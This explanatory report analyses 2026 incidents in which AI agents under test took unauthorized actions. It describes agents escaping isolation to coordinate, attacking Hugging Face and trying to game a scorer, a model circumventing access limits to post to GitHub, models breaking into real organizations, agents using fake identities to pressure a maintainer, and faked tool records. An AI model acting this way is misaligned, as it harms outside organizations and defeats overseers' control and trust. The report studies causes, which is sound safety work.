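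Repeated trials would help separate the explanations. When Hägele and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, its response changed with nearly every attempt, which a fixed goal of self-preservation would not produce. But the model was only answering a question, and an agent with tools may behave differently. A better test would run the same agent through the same scenario many times, with and without a goal in the prompt. If harm occurred only when the prompt supplied a goal, that would point to the prompt, or to a habit of following it too far. Harm that occurred in both conditions and always served the same end would be much stronger evidence that the agent had learned a wrong goal in training.

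## Unauthorized actions by AI agents in 2026

In most of the earlier experiments, agents could not cause damage outside a simulation. In 2026, agents being tested acted against real organizations, so these incidents can show real-world harm. But they are weaker evidence than the experiments about what caused the harm. An agent that competently does something unauthorized may have generalized wrongly from correct feedback, done what its reward favoured, followed unclear instructions or misread a faulty test.

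### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. An agent succeeds by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the program protects. Each agent was told to use one specified weakness and warned that any other method would fail. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

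METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate on an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

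According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents ran code on Hugging Face's production systems, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

### Three other incidents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a useful improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's rules said to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, then posted to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post,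 but other participants had already seen the method, and several later records cite it.

Three Anthropic models broke into the systems of three organizations during "capture the flag" exercises. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that the models were given a fictional scenario in which the flag was on another machine, and that basic techniques were enough to break in. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that the exercises were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed were affected, and that four of the six involved the same organization.

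The fourth incident happened while the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models on two cybersecurity challenges. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to approve the code. AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, states that the attempts failed and that AISI knew of no real-world harm.

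### Classifying the incidents

The first three questions in the table help decide whether an incident is a case of goal misgeneralization. The last question is relevant to the claim about planning and variety, which an incident supports only if the task's length or novelty helped cause the incident.

| Incident | Correct feedback in training? | Competent? | Goal that fits the behaviour | Did length or novelty matter? |
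|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Not always | Yes | Get the scorer to award a pass | Length probably, novelty less clearly |
| Post to GitHub | Not established | Yes | Complete the benchmark's own steps | Length probably |
| Three organizations | Not established | Yes | Get the flag | Novelty possibly |
| AISI's challenges | Not established | In part, since the attempts failed | Solve the challenge | Not established |

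### What training had rewarded

OpenAI's technical report gives the fullest account of training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the hidden original, copied it and received a positive reward. In another task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI reviewed the agents' written reasoning and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

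Langosco and colleagues' test would classify these as reward misspecification. If the model learned from them that any route to success was acceptable, it was generalizing accurately from its training when it attacked Hugging Face.

Broken tools or missing files also made some training tasks impossible to complete by permitted means, which OpenAI had not intended. An agent that stays within its limits on such a task gets no reward, so training can only reinforce unauthorized success. These tasks do distinguish "finish the task by permitted means" from "finish the task", but they reward the second goal, which is the wrong one.

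Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy would not help here, because it requires a correct reward in the distinguishing situations. It might make things worse. Once one agent had cheated successfully, an agent that behaved well would appear to have high regret, and a program that selects tasks by regret would keep choosing the broken task.

The message board may have started differently. OpenAI trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, where cooperation was useful and allowed. The company believes that the models generalized from this to improvised channels in tasks where the tool was switched off, and that training then reinforced the habit. In one training run, the rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

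If OpenAI is right, the habit began as something close to goal misgeneralization and then grew because of misspecified reward. Training a similar model without the collaboration tool would test this explanation.

There is less evidence about the other incidents. In a later assessment of its own cases, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. It found that biased reasoning had become less common across its production models and tentatively credits newer training environments. If that is right, training affects the behaviour, but the earlier feedback could have been wrong or could have left such situations out. AISI tested other developers' models, so its runs show how those models behaved but not what their training had rewarded.

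### Which goal fits the behaviour?

ExploitGym happened to make it possible to tell apart several goals that usually lead to the same behavior. Within hours, agents on the message board had found a way to produce the flag for any task without attacking the target program. An agent that cared only about having the flag could have submitted it and stopped.

However, the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had not included that check, so simply submitting the flag would have earned them full marks. Instead, they worked for days on ways to make the scorer accept an illegitimate flag. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

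METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour:

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons. The main reason was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. However, METR found these two reasons hard to separate and did not have time to check the classifications closely. OpenAI's report emphasizes the search for solutions more.

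Neither motive explains why some agents risked failing their own task so that others could learn from the result. Many of them believed they could no longer pass, so they may have thought they had little to lose. But agents also shared tools and discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, which is better explained by a goal of helping the group than by a goal of passing.

The agents are unlikely to have simply misunderstood their task. Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the models might not have considered their actions cheating, but METR later found that agents often stated in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a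 human, but none of them did.

The other incidents provide less evidence about the agents' goals. One post to GitHub is consistent with a goal of completing the benchmark's own steps, but also with a goal of publishing the result. OpenAI's long-horizon model misbehaved in a second case by trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. After a security check blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing and told the user so. That looks more like pursuing success by any available means, but not like an attempt to deceive the user.

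The models in Anthropic's and AISI's tests were pursuing the objective they had been given. If they had the wrong goal, it was to achieve an objective without regard to whether the means were acceptable, a possibility the constructed scenarios also raised.

### Instructions and faulty tests

The accidental internet connection explains how Anthropic's models could reach real organizations, but not why they took the opportunity to do harm. The fictional scenario makes their motives harder to judge, because a model might have mistaken a company's real server for part of the exercise. If so, it had a false belief about its situation, and pursuing the same goal might have done no harm in a properly sealed test.

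Anthropic nonetheless calls the problem misalignment and acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of anything so severe. In its first disclosure, Anthropic said the models lacked the filters and monitoring it uses for public versions but had received their normal safety training. That training did not prevent the break-ins, which is consistent with the finding that models can give safe answers and still act unsafely.

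AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters disabled, to find out what they can do. Out-Law reports that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. Missing instructions could explain why an agent strayed onto an unrelated website, but they are a poor explanation for fake identities. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI treated the fake identities as part of a pattern of potentially deceptive behaviour.

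In the GitHub case, the instructions conflicted. A model that followed the wrong ones might only have misjudged which took priority, or forgotten the restriction. Forgetting would be a capability failure. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember kept a model aligned for longer. But neither forgetting nor confusion explains why the model spent an hour getting around a restriction that had plainly blocked it.

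The Hugging Face agents had clear instructions and discussed them at length, but prompting still seems to matter a great deal. OpenAI built a new test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that using the system prompt and scaffold from its public products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

A model that behaves well after a prompt change is clearly capable of behaving well, which satisfies the first condition in Shah and colleagues' definition. Its good behavior is also evidence against a fixed goal that it pursues regardless of instructions. However, OpenAI changed the prompt and the scaffold together and calls some of these experiments preliminary. OpenAI had also stopped running the research model by July 25, so the result may not apply to that model.

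### Long, impossible and unfamiliar tasks

OpenAI gave the ExploitGym agents different amounts of reasoning to spend, and those with more were likelier to take part in the message board. Since OpenAI set these amounts itself, this is better evidence than most incidents provide. But a longer run also gives an agent more chances to do something wrong. If an agent had a constant 2% chance of breaking out in any hour, it would have a 38% chance of doing so within a day:

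$$1-(1-0.02)^{24}\approx 0.38.$$

The risk per hour would have to rise during a run to show that long work makes agents more willing to break rules. Agents that ran for longer were also more likely to come across the message board, and joining it made them much more likely to take part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

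The difficulty of the task had a clearer effect. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. In proportion to their numbers, unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as solved ones. According to METR, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the specified weakness.

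An impossible task does not demand much planning, because no amount of planning would solve it. The finding therefore supports the narrower claim that agents look for forbidden methods when no permitted one works. OpenAI's earlier models gave up when they met such restrictions, whereas its long-horizon model kept trying. This suggests that persistence matters, though the models presumably also differed in skill.

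Planning did increase the damage at Hugging Face. Agents divided the work, appointed coordinators, shared tools and passed on their notes before their time ran out. METR believes they reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This supports the third link in the overall claim, that a wrong goal does more harm in a capable agent, wherever the goal came from. The Anthropic cases show that serious harm can require little sophistication, since exploiting weak passwords was among the techniques that worked.

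OpenAI also attributes part of the behaviour to novelty, because the message board put the models in a situation unlike those they typically trained in. But the research model had trained during a period when agents were already using an improvised board and reaching the internet, so the situation may have been less new to it than OpenAI's explanation suggests.

As for variety, none of the four incidents compares agents trained on more varied tasks with agents trained on less varied ones.

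### Limits of incident reports

Most incident reports lack a comparison group. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, but METR's main set of transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the board. Those transcripts can show how these agents behaved, but not how they differed from agents that never looked for a forbidden route. OpenAI's comparisons of reasoning budgets, unsolved tasks and prompts are useful exceptions.

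Knowing the total number of runs allows rates to be compared only if the runs are similar. Anthropic reported six affected runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI reported 10 in 122, or about one in 12. Anthropic's total includes every reviewed run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whereas AISI's total consists of attempts at two challenges with open access. The nearly 2,000-fold difference therefore doesn't mean that AISI's agents were that much more dangerous, and neither rate measures the risk in ordinary use.

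Severity also affects which cases people find. AISI began investigating after it noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and Anthropic reviewed its old runs after OpenAI's disclosure. An agent that quietly pursued a slightly wrong goal in an office task would not have prompted either investigation. Three of the four incidents come from tests in which models were asked to attack computer systems, with some of the usual safeguards off. Such tests are likely to turn up break-ins, so they are weak evidence about whether planning-heavy work in general is riskier than other work.

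The transcripts are imperfect evidence too. Agents had faked tool records in about 7% of those that METR examined, although the examples it found were small and obvious. METR also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and worried that the model's summaries were too charitable to the agents.

The scope METR agreed with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had called for investigations into both the motives behind such behaviour and their origins in training. METR's own investigation could address only the motives. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version, though METR states that the published version discloses any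 removals important to the conclusions. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted outside investigators to have editorial independence.

Anthropic has since turned part of its incident into a repeatable test, a misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise with no permitted solution. Researchers can run each model through it many times and count how often it stops. The exercise would show which models break the rules when they cannot succeed honestly, but to find out why, researchers would still need to know what the models' training had rewarded.
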